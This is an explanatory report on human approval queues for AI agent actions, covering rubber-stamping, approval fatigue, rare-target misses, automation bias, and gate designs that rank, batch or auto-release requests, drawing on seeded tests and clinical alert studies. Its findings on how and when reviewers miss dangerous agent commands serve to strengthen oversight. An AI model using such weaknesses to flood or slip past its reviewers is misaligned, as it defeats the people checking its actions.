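# Preventing Rubber-Stamping in Human Approval Queues: Ranking, Batching and Forced Context

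## What is an approval queue, and when does approval become a rubber stamp?

An approval queue is a list of proposed actions, each waiting for a person to approve, reject or change it. Finance departments use them for payments, IT departments use them for requests to access restricted systems, and hospital pharmacists work through a similar list of drug orders. A newer source of requests is AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks each step towards a goal and carries it out with tools, for example by running a command, editing a file, querying a database or sending an email. Some of these steps are hard or impossible to reverse, so developers commonly make the agent wait for a person's approval before taking them.

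The pause protects people only if the reviewer's answer depends on what the agent is about to do. When there are many requests and almost all are harmless, reviewers may approve whatever appears, including a dangerous request.

### The path of one request

Suppose an agent managing a customer database decides to delete every record older than five years. The documentation of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, describes how a typical system handles this. The model produces a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its inputs (here, the deletion command). Before the tool runs, the software checks the call against a policy the developer wrote. If the policy requires a person's decision, the software pauses the agent and saves its state. A reviewer then sees the tool's name, its inputs and a description, and can approve the call, edit the inputs, or reject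 the call with feedback. For tools that only ask the user a question, the reviewer can reply directly. The tool runs after an approval or an edit. If the reviewer rejects the call, the software sends the feedback to the model without running the tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes nearly the same sequence for OpenAI's toolkit, and adds that a developer can store the paused run and resume it whenever the decision arrives.

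The gate is the point at which the software checks the call. It either escalates the request, which means sending it to a person, or releases it automatically, which means letting it proceed, with a record, without a person's decision. In LangChain's software, a developer can attach a condition to a tool so that, for example, deleting ten rows goes straight through while deleting a whole table pauses. The reviewer never sees the calls that go straight through, so whoever writes the condition has already made part of the decision. Other gates use a risk score, which estimates how much harm a request would do if someone wrongly approved it, weighted by how likely the request is to be wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a simple version for coding agents, in which the gate scores each action from 0 to 100 and escalates those at or above a threshold.

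When no reviewer answers, one of LangChain's two modes leaves the request pending and does not run its tool. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, after which the request passes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. If the system instead approved requests on timeout, actions would go ahead without review.

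The description is the weakest part of this path, because the reviewer judges the action from a few lines of text that may omit the information needed to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, counted uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. According to the study, the prompts show commands but not what the commands will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so a reviewer could read the whole prompt and still have no basis for a decision.

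### Inline prompts and sortable queues

Many approvals never enter a queue. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission while it works. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent asks to run "npm test", which runs a project's tests. The user sees the command and the description "Run the test suite", and can answer yes, answer no, hand such decisions to an automated check, or answer yes and add "don't ask again" for commands of that form. This last answer creates a standing approval, a rule that approves all future requests of a kind.

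An inline prompt is a request that interrupts the person and must be answered as it arrives. The person sees one request at a time, in the order the agent produces them, so they cannot sort the requests or know whether the next one will matter more.

An approval queue collects requests in one place, so software can put the dangerous ones at the top, group similar ones, or send each to the colleague who knows the system concerned. DBOS's *Agent Inbox*, a demonstration application, lists the agents waiting for approval, and each can wait for hours or days. According to AWS, on-the-spot confirmation suits interactive tools whose user is also the approver, while a separate approval application suits work with dedicated reviewers. A queue can cause delays because the agent's task stops until somebody reviews the request.

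Some products fall in between, such as Claude Code's "agent view", which Anthropic describes as one screen for all of a user's background sessions, with those that need input near the top. But the list sorts sessions by whether they are waiting, not by how much damage the pending action could do, and the user still has to open a session to answer its permission prompt.

### Four outcomes

Here, a request is bad if a well-informed reviewer would stop it, and harmless otherwise. A reviewer can approve or stop either kind, so there are four possible outcomes.

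| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Bad request | Miss: the harm goes ahead | Catch: the review has done its job |
| Harmless request | Correct approval: the work continues | Needless rejection: useful work stops or starts again |

An edit fits into the same table. If the reviewer changes a bad request so that the harm is gone, that is a catch.

The catch rate is the share of bad requests that the reviewer stops. A reviewer who stops 24 of 30 bad requests has a catch rate of 80%. The rate doesn't count harmless requests (the bottom row of the table), so a reviewer could reach 100% by rejecting everything. It therefore means little without the share of harmless requests that the reviewer lets through. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers, explains its measures with the example of an overseer that would bring most work to a halt because it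 rejects 58% of correct recommendations along with 99% of errors.

A false alarm is a harmless request that the gate sends to a person. Both cells of the bottom row are false alarms, because the request used some of the reviewer's attention whichever way the reviewer decided. Turan uses the term the same way, but some other work does not. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. Work in that tradition generally counts a false alarm when the observer reacts wrongly, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) accordingly uses the term only for correct recommendations that the overseer rejects. A false-alarm rate of 58% therefore describes an overcautious gate in Turan's paper and an overcautious reviewer in *Beyond Accuracy*.

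Requests also don't divide into bad and harmless as cleanly as the table suggests, so the catch rate for borderline requests depends on whose standard decides what counts as bad. Turan had a language model play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic, one strict about compliance) and label the same 125 agent actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The reviewers were simulated, and everyday requests would probably produce less disagreement because Turan deliberately filled the set with hard cases.

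### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Rubber-stamping is approving requests regardless of what they contain. In terms of the table, a reviewer who rubber-stamps is about as likely to approve a bad request as a harmless one. The definition is based on the pattern of decisions rather than the reviewer's motives, so it covers both someone who clicks without looking and someone who looks hard at an opaque command and approves it because nothing in it stands out.

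One common cause of rubber-stamping is approval fatigue, in which a reviewer's scrutiny falls as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Reviewer capacity is the number of requests a person can review before the catch rate starts to fall. But a reviewer can rubber-stamp even the first request of the morning if its description is empty or a manager wants the work done by noon.

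It is tempting to read rubber-stamping off the approval rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes a rate that high to suggest that many of them click reflexively. They may well do so, but the percentage cannot establish it. The overall approval rate mixes two separate rates:

approval rate = (share harmless × chance of approving a harmless request) + (share bad × chance of approving a bad request)

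If 30 of every 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves the 970 harmless ones and rejects the 30 bad ones, for an approval rate of 97% and a catch rate of 100%. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 requests at random also has an approval rate of 97%, but on average catches only about one of the 30 bad requests, a catch rate of 3%.

An approval rate limits the possible catch rate, but calculating that limit requires knowing how common bad requests are. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were bad, a reviewer who approved 97% would have rejected only 30, and so could have caught at most 30% of the bad ones. In practice, the share of bad requests is usually unknown.

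A seeded test gives better evidence. Someone places a known-bad request in the queue, makes sure it can't take effect, and checks whether the reviewer stops it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting errors in an agent's output because a missed error is direct evidence that the user's judgement has slipped. Anthropic has run a test of this kind, and paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. That result is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure.

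### Two hundred requests a day

In this invented example, one reviewer receives 200 requests a day, in three classes. The harm figures show how much harm a wrong approval would cause.

| Class | Requests a day | Chance that a request is wrong | Harm per wrong approval | Expected wrong requests a day | Expected daily loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 160 | 1% | $50 | 1.6 | $80 |
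| Moderate | 36 | 2% | $2,000 | 0.72 | $1,440 |
| Severe | 4 | 2% | $500,000 | 0.08 | $40,000 |
| Total | 200 | | | 2.4 | $41,520 |

The expected loss in each row is the number of requests times the chance of error times the harm. The four severe requests make up 2% of the day's work but 96% of the expected loss, while the 160 routine ones make up 80% of the work and about 0.2% of the loss. Approving a request without reading it costs an average of 50 cents if the request is routine and $10,000 if it is severe.

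On an average day, 197.6 of the 200 requests are false alarms, so a perfect reviewer would approve 98.8% of requests. A reviewer who never reads them would approve 100%, and a manager looking at a monthly summary could easily overlook the difference of two or three requests a day.

The catch rate can mislead here as well, because it counts every bad request equally, however large the loss. A reviewer who stopped every bad routine request and no others would catch two thirds of all bad requests but prevent only $80 of a $41,520 loss. A reviewer who stopped only the bad severe requests would catch about 3% and prevent $40,000. For a queue like this one, it makes sense to calculate the catch rate separately for each class.

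Severe errors are also rare. A wrong severe request turns up about once every twelve or thirteen working days, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would have roughly a 45% chance of going ten working days without letting one through. That reviewer would learn very little from experience until one caused harm.

Organisations seldom know their error rates as precisely as this example assumes, harm varies within a class, and some wrong approvals can be reversed before they do any harm. But the example does show how routine requests can fill most of the queue while a few severe ones account for most of the loss. Three changes to the queue try to correct for this mismatch. Ranking by consequence shows the reviewer the requests with the highest risk scores first, so that the four severe ones do not wait behind 160 routine ones. Batching puts similar low-risk requests into a group, called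 a batch, that the reviewer settles with one decision, so that routine work takes fewer decisions. Forced context replaces the plain approve button with a forced-context interface, a screen that the reviewer cannot pass without viewing or using the facts that should determine the decision. A more familiar device, the confirmation token, is a word, name or number that the approver must type before the approval takes effect, and typing it may or may not bring those facts to mind.

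## Why do reviewers stop reading what they approve?

Reviewers might stop reading because there are too many requests, because the same ones keep coming back, because almost none turn out to be bad, or because the machine that proposes them is usually right. Each cause calls for a different remedy. The most direct measurement of the problem is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, which showed how much reviewers missed but was not designed in a way that could show why.

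### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because the swap changed only what the tester saw.

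Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
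| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier recognised as dangerous, so most of the dangerous commands they approved were not opaque ones like "python3 setup.py". But a classifier may recognise a command that a tester would have to look up, and Anthropic does not report how well the testers knew such commands.

Early in a session, the testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce a decline like this, but it does not explain the low starting rate, because fatigue had little time to build up by then. If the testers had kept their early rate throughout, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. The size of the decline is uncertain. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the swap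 at random, and testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

The result also calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a week of her work. But people who know they are in an evaluation might take more care than usual. Sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

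Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so the 5% is hard to interpret. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts in everyday use. If the testers rejected harmless commands at about that rate, after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to stop a dangerous command than a harmless one, which is rubber-stamping in the strict sense.

The approval rate in everyday use has risen from the 93% Anthropic gave in an earlier post to 97%, but this may be because the mix of users has changed or because newer models propose fewer bad commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do not approve everything they see.

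### Too many requests and too many repeats

Hospitals have a longer record of this problem. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert, for example if the drug interacts badly with another. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Overriding an alert is therefore like approving a request that the gate has flagged. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96%.

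Those figures, like approval rates, do not measure carelessness. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) examined 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a Belgian teaching hospital. Doctors had overridden 88.2% of them. Pharmacists then reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and judged that 96.8% needed no action. About half of all the alerts concerned two blood thinners, usually because the doctor had replaced one with the other. The software checked for any interacting drug within seven days before or after the new order, so it flagged these replacements even when the patient never took both drugs at once.

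If the reviewed overrides were typical and the doctors were right to accept the alerts they accepted, a perfectly attentive doctor would still have overridden about 85% of the alerts (96.8% of 88.2%). The actual rate was only about three points higher. That difference matters because the pharmacists recommended a change after 453 of the overrides they reviewed, and the doctors accepted 79% of those recommendations.

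Ancker and colleagues studied what drives such rates up. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013, which contained about 1.3 million reminders (such as to offer a vaccine or order a test) and 326,000 drug alerts. One possible cause was overload, in which a person gets more information than they have time or attention to sort. The other was desensitisation, in which each repetition of the same alert makes it less effective.

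The results partly supported the overload explanation. For each extra reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, but the number of patients or visits a clinician had made no difference to acceptance. The 30% is a relative fall, so if one clinician accepts 20% of reminders, a similar colleague who receives one more per visit would be expected to accept about 14%, and one who receives two more about 10%.

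Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, defined as the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in their share. Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate little room to fall.

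These comparisons between clinicians are observational, and a low acceptance rate does not prove that anyone stopped reading. After overriding a reminder the first time, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats. A clinician who clicked without reading would produce that pattern, but so would one who had considered the reminder once and still had the same good reason to override it.

A randomised trial described by Ancker and colleagues provides better evidence that volume reduces reading. Recipients were sent public health messages by email, fax or text, and their odds of recalling a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message a week. However, Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Overload probably contributes, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

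The remedy for overload is to send fewer uninformative requests, especially repeats of the same question. In an approval queue, that could mean settling repeats in a batch or with a standing approval. Managers should be careful about how they judge the result, because the figures can improve without anyone reading more carefully. In one hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital withdrew irrelevant alerts. Withdrawing alerts that pharmacists always override could produce that drop by itself. If they override 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital withdraws 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

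### Desensitisation over time

If people become numb to an alert through exposure, they should accept it most often when it is new. Ancker and colleagues tested this by tracking how often 46 clinicians accepted six reminders each month after the reminders were introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell only for the reminder about flu vaccination in patients over 65, and the researchers thought this was probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. For two other reminders, acceptance rose slowly for six months and then declined. The other three showed no clear pattern.

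Six reminders are not many, and other evidence points the other way. The same paper cites a randomised study of alerts that asked doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Several said they had read an alert properly at first, then came to recognise it by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading the rest. Some said they had stopped doing this after making a mistake, but had gradually slipped back into the habit.

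The two sets of findings may be compatible. The clinicians in New York typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they could already have been numb to reminders in general when a new one arrived. Its acceptance rate would then start low and stay low. People can also be wrong about why their own habits changed, and 20 volunteers cannot show how common the experience is.

Neither study can explain why Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. Monthly averages would not show a decline that happens over an afternoon and resets overnight. If tiredness causes the decline, the natural remedy is to limit the number of requests per sitting. If familiarity causes it, Ancker and colleagues suggest withdrawing old alerts or changing how they look. The interviews with junior doctors give some reason to doubt that a new look would work for long.

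### When bad requests are rare

People are more likely to miss a target when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain the target. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the founding experiment, which used an artificial baggage-screening task. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* repeats these figures and lists later studies that found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers on mammograms.

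Detection can be much worse for still rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

Trained professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports what amounts to a seeded test at a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 known cases, half of them cancers, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers.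 Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers.

All six of these readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers the service had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. But the researchers argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have worked against the result they found.

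The explanation seems to be that people want more evidence before raising an alarm when problems are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, observers' ability to tell them from other items hardly changed, but their threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. That is a very large shift, although smaller studies reported bigger effects and publication bias may have inflated the average.

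An invented example shows what a higher threshold does. Suppose the reviewer's impression of each request's danger is a number, and the reviewer rejects any request above a threshold. Of 1,000 requests, 10 are bad. Harmless requests average 0 and bad ones average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold for rejecting | Catch rate | Bad requests caught | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
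| 1.5 | 93% | 9.3 | 66 |
| 2.5 | 69% | 6.9 | 6 |

Raising the threshold spares the reviewer 60 needless rejections and lets through 2.4 more bad requests. This is sensible if a miss does less harm than about 25 needless rejections, as is probably true for many everyday judgements, but it is a terrible trade for a request that could delete a production database. The reviewer in this example is no lazier or less perceptive than before, and may still be reading every request.

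Approval queues may not produce the same shift as visual search. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn not to expect one. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback. In those experiments, people did the opposite, stretching a category to include more things as its members became rarer. Judging a command is arguably closer to classifying an item than to searching a picture, but a reviewer whose approvals are never followed by trouble is still getting a kind of feedback, though it is slow and unreliable.

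Rarity also doesn't fully explain the results of Anthropic's experiment. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the prevalence was about 2% for those who had seen about 50 prompts. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, whereas observers in the visual-search experiment missed 30% of targets at half that prevalence. The tasks are very different, but one likely reason for the gap is that the observers knew what they were looking for, while nobody had told the testers to look for anything.

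If rarity is the cause, the remedy is to make bad requests a larger share of what the reviewer sees. Releasing harmless requests automatically does this, but the gain can be small. In the earlier example, an average of 2.4 out of 200 requests a day are wrong, or 1.2%. Automatically releasing all 160 routine requests would leave 40 a day, of which 0.8 would be wrong, or 2%. The reviewer would have far less to read, which helps with overload, but bad requests would still be rare. Raising their share to the 50% used in the laboratory studies would require releasing about 195 of the 197.6 harmless requests and none of the bad ones, and a gate that accurate would make the reviewer almost unnecessary.

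Another option is to add known-bad requests to the queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known answers, followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets the students found. It helped mainly with targets that resembled the added ones, so planting fake database deletions might do little to help a reviewer notice a leaked password. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen.

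According to Becker and colleagues, earlier researchers could not remove the effect by making observers wait before answering, or reduce it by showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. A countdown on the approve button would therefore do little to prevent the errors that rarity causes, though it might have other effects.

### Deference to the machine's proposal

The radiologists and baggage screeners in these studies had to find the problem themselves. Someone reviewing an AI agent's request starts from a proposal, usually with a confident description. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

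*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the size of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and scored each on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested score that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

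| Experience of the readers | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The "AI" was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not how they work with a tool they have used for months.

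*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, found a much smaller effect. Incorrect AI feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. This may be partly because participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing any feedback, so they had an answer to compare with the AI's. The studies differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

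Deference would help explain why Anthropic's testers did badly even at the start of a session, when they could hardly have been tired. But every tester was reviewing an agent's commands, so to isolate deference, an experimenter would have to show some reviewers the same dangerous commands and tell them a human colleague had proposed them. The fluent, assured language of generative models may also make people defer more, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

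Cutting the number of requests would not eliminate deference, since a reviewer can defer on the only request of the day. Better agents may make deference worse, because they make bad proposals rarer and their long runs of good proposals build trust, as the first 10 mammograms did. The radiography result suggests that reviewers should form a judgement before they see the machine's answer. For a payment, the approver might first read the invoice and enter the amount and the payee's account number, and only then see what the agent proposes to pay.

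## Can asking for more approvals make a system less safe?

If reviewers read less carefully as requests pile up, each harmless request takes a few seconds to read and also makes the reviewer slightly less likely to stop a harmful one later. Past some point, a system that asks for more approvals could therefore let more harm through. Turan modeled this argument with an agent, a gate and a reviewer who gets tired.

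### A model of a tiring reviewer

One formula describes the reviewer:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is a request's position in the reviewer's workload, so ℓ = 30 means the thirtieth request the gate has sent. The reliability r(ℓ) is the chance that the reviewer stops that request if it is dangerous. C is the reviewer's capacity, the slope is the reliability lost with each request beyond C, and r_min is the lowest value reliability can reach. Turan set the slope to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With C = 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous request among the first 25, but has an 80% chance of stopping one at position 35, a 50% chance at position 50, and a 20% chance from position 65 onwards.

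Turan ran this reviewer on the 125 agent actions that the three simulated reviewers had also labelled, using fixed rules and a language model to supply the risk scores. A dangerous action could get through if the gate released it automatically, or if the gate escalated it to a reviewer too tired to stop it. Lowering the gate's threshold for escalation makes the first kind of miss rarer, but it also lengthens the queue, which makes the second more common.

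A perfect reviewer would never miss an escalated action, so the safest policy would be to escalate everything. Once the reviewer can tire, the safest policy in the model is to escalate less:

| Reviewer capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Danger that passes at that rate | Danger that passes at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

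At a capacity of 25, moving from the safest rate to full escalation gives the reviewer 45 more actions to read, and about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions get through.

The percentages deserve little weight. The gate scored these hard cases badly, and one person labeled which actions counted as dangerous. Those 83 actions include 31 that the gate should block and 52 that only need someone's approval. A tired reviewer who approves one of the 52 may do no harm, since an alert reviewer might have approved it too.

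The order of the list also seems to have mattered. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, 51.5% of them would have passed at full escalation with C = 25, according to the formula. The reported figure is 57%, which suggests that the dangerous actions tended to come late, when the simulated reviewer was already tired.

### The 200 requests in random order

An everyday queue contains far less danger than Turan's test set. The invented example of 200 requests a day is closer to one, with its 160 routine requests, 36 moderate ones and 4 severe ones. Suppose they arrive in random order and one reviewer with a capacity of 25 reads them all. The reviewer's reliability is:

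- 100% for the first 25 requests, which adds 25 to the total
- 59% on average for the next 40, which adds 23.6
- 20% for the last 135, which adds 27

The total is 75.6, and dividing it by 200 gives an average catch rate of 37.8%. Each request is equally likely to land anywhere in the queue, so severe and routine requests have this same expected catch rate. The review therefore prevents 37.8% of the $41,520 expected loss and leaves about $25,800.

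Now suppose the gate can tell the classes apart and releases some requests automatically.

| Requests the reviewer reads | Average catch rate on those requests | Expected daily loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | $41,520 |
| 4 severe | 100% | $1,520 |
| 4 severe, 21 moderate | 100% | $680 |
| 4 severe, 36 moderate | 94% | $2,570 |
| All 200 | 37.8% | $25,800 |

Reading everything is much better than reading nothing, but it leaves ten times as much loss as reading only the severe and moderate requests. A reviewer who also reads the 160 routine requests loses most of their ability to stop the severe and moderate ones.

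This gate makes no mistakes, which is unrealistic, but even a poor gate could result in less loss than full escalation. If it wrongly released two of the four severe requests every day and sent the reviewer the other 38 severe and moderate requests, about $21,100 of loss would remain. The result also depends on the random order of requests, because routine requests cannot tire a reviewer who has already handled the severe ones.

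By the same logic, a flood of harmless requests can use up a reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "oversight saturation" as the point at which agents act faster than people can review, and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly fails. A reviewer's capacity does not grow when they take on more agents. Five agents that each send a manageable 40 requests a day would together produce the queue of 200.

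### Research on when to defer to a person

Turan does not claim the idea of a limited or tiring reviewer as new. It comes from research on learning to defer, in which an algorithm decides some cases itself and sends others to a human expert. The simplest version sends the expert the cases where the algorithm's confidence is low. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the expert is to be right, because sending a hard case doesn't help if the expert would get it wrong too.

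If each case goes to whoever is most likely to get it right, an expert who is better than everyone else will receive every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by limiting how many cases each expert can receive. Its method, DeCCaF, uses one model to estimate whether a case is fraudulent and another to estimate how likely each expert is to judge it correctly. Both models give more weight to costly errors. A solver then takes a batch of cases, such as a day's work, and looks for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions within everyone's limit.

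Alves and colleagues tested the method on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, and report that it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. The simulated analysts have limits but don't tire, so they review the last case of the day as carefully as the first. A simulation like this can show that attention is scarce, but not that an extra request makes a reviewer perform worse.

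*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds human fatigue to the problem of deciding which cases to pass to a person. In its method, FALCON, the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve as cases accumulate. After the warm-up, each case passed to the person makes their later decisions less reliable, so the algorithm learns through repeated simulation when a case is worth that loss of accuracy.

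Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that ignore fatigue, using an image-classification task. They averaged accuracy over every possible division of the work between human and machine. When each method was trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern, FALCON beat the best of the other methods by 0.8 percentage points if the simulated person hardly tired, 3.8 points under normal fatigue and 5.0 points under rapid fatigue. Tracking fatigue therefore helps if people do tire, but these simulated people tired because the researchers had programmed them to. The only check against human behaviour used a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

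The quality of the gate also affects how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 200 cases a day, that is about 78 reviews for the first system and 59 for the second, a large difference for a reviewer whose capacity is near those numbers.

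### How much fatigue does the argument need?

Turan's curve follows directly from the formula, which assumes that reliability falls steeply after 25 requests. That assumption makes long queues dangerous in the model. Turan chose the slope and the floor without fitting them to real reviewers, and says the result still needs to be tested in a human study.

The model also treats a fresh reviewer as never missing anything, which is very generous. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, less than the 20% that the formula assigns to an exhausted reviewer. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers err even when fresh, and treats the model's estimates of how much danger gets past them as lower bounds.

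The 200-request example shows how much these assumptions matter. The table below compares a gate that sends the reviewer all 200 requests with one that releases the 160 routine requests automatically. The second row assumes that the testers' early catch rate lasts for 50 requests and then drops to the 5% that Anthropic measured late in a session. The third row assumes that the radiologists' rate falls steadily over 100 requests and then stays at 66%.

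| Catch rate of the reviewer | Loss that remains after reading all 200 | Loss that remains after reading only 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, C = 25 | $25,800 | $2,570 |
| 17% for 50 requests, then 5% | $38,200 | $34,500 |
| 78%, falling to 66% | $12,900 | $10,200 |
| 78% throughout | $9,130 | $9,200 |

With any of the three declining reviewers, reading fewer requests is safer. Reading the routine requests prevents at most $80 of loss a day, while the other 40 requests account for $41,440. Reading the routine requests therefore does more harm than good if it lowers the catch rate on the other 40 by more than about a fifth of a percentage point. If harm were spread more evenly across the requests, it would take a larger decline to outweigh the benefit of reading the routine ones.

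The size of the benefit is much less certain. Cutting the queue to 40 requests removes nine tenths of the remaining loss for Turan's reviewer, but about a tenth for a reviewer like Anthropic's testers, because someone who misses 83% of dangerous requests when fresh will also miss most of them in a short queue. If real reviewers resemble the testers, cutting the number of requests will not make human approval safe unless reviewers also catch more dangerous requests when fresh.

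### Do real reviewers tire?

A tiny decline would be enough in a queue like this one, so the argument depends mainly on whether there is any decline at all. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of the question, found none. It analysed screening mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Two experts from a group of 360 had independently examined each woman's images.

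The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall as they read 200 cases in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more. They got faster, from about 74 seconds a case to 55. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Differences between the women are unlikely to explain this, because in one arm of the trial that supplied the data, the two experts read the cases in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern.

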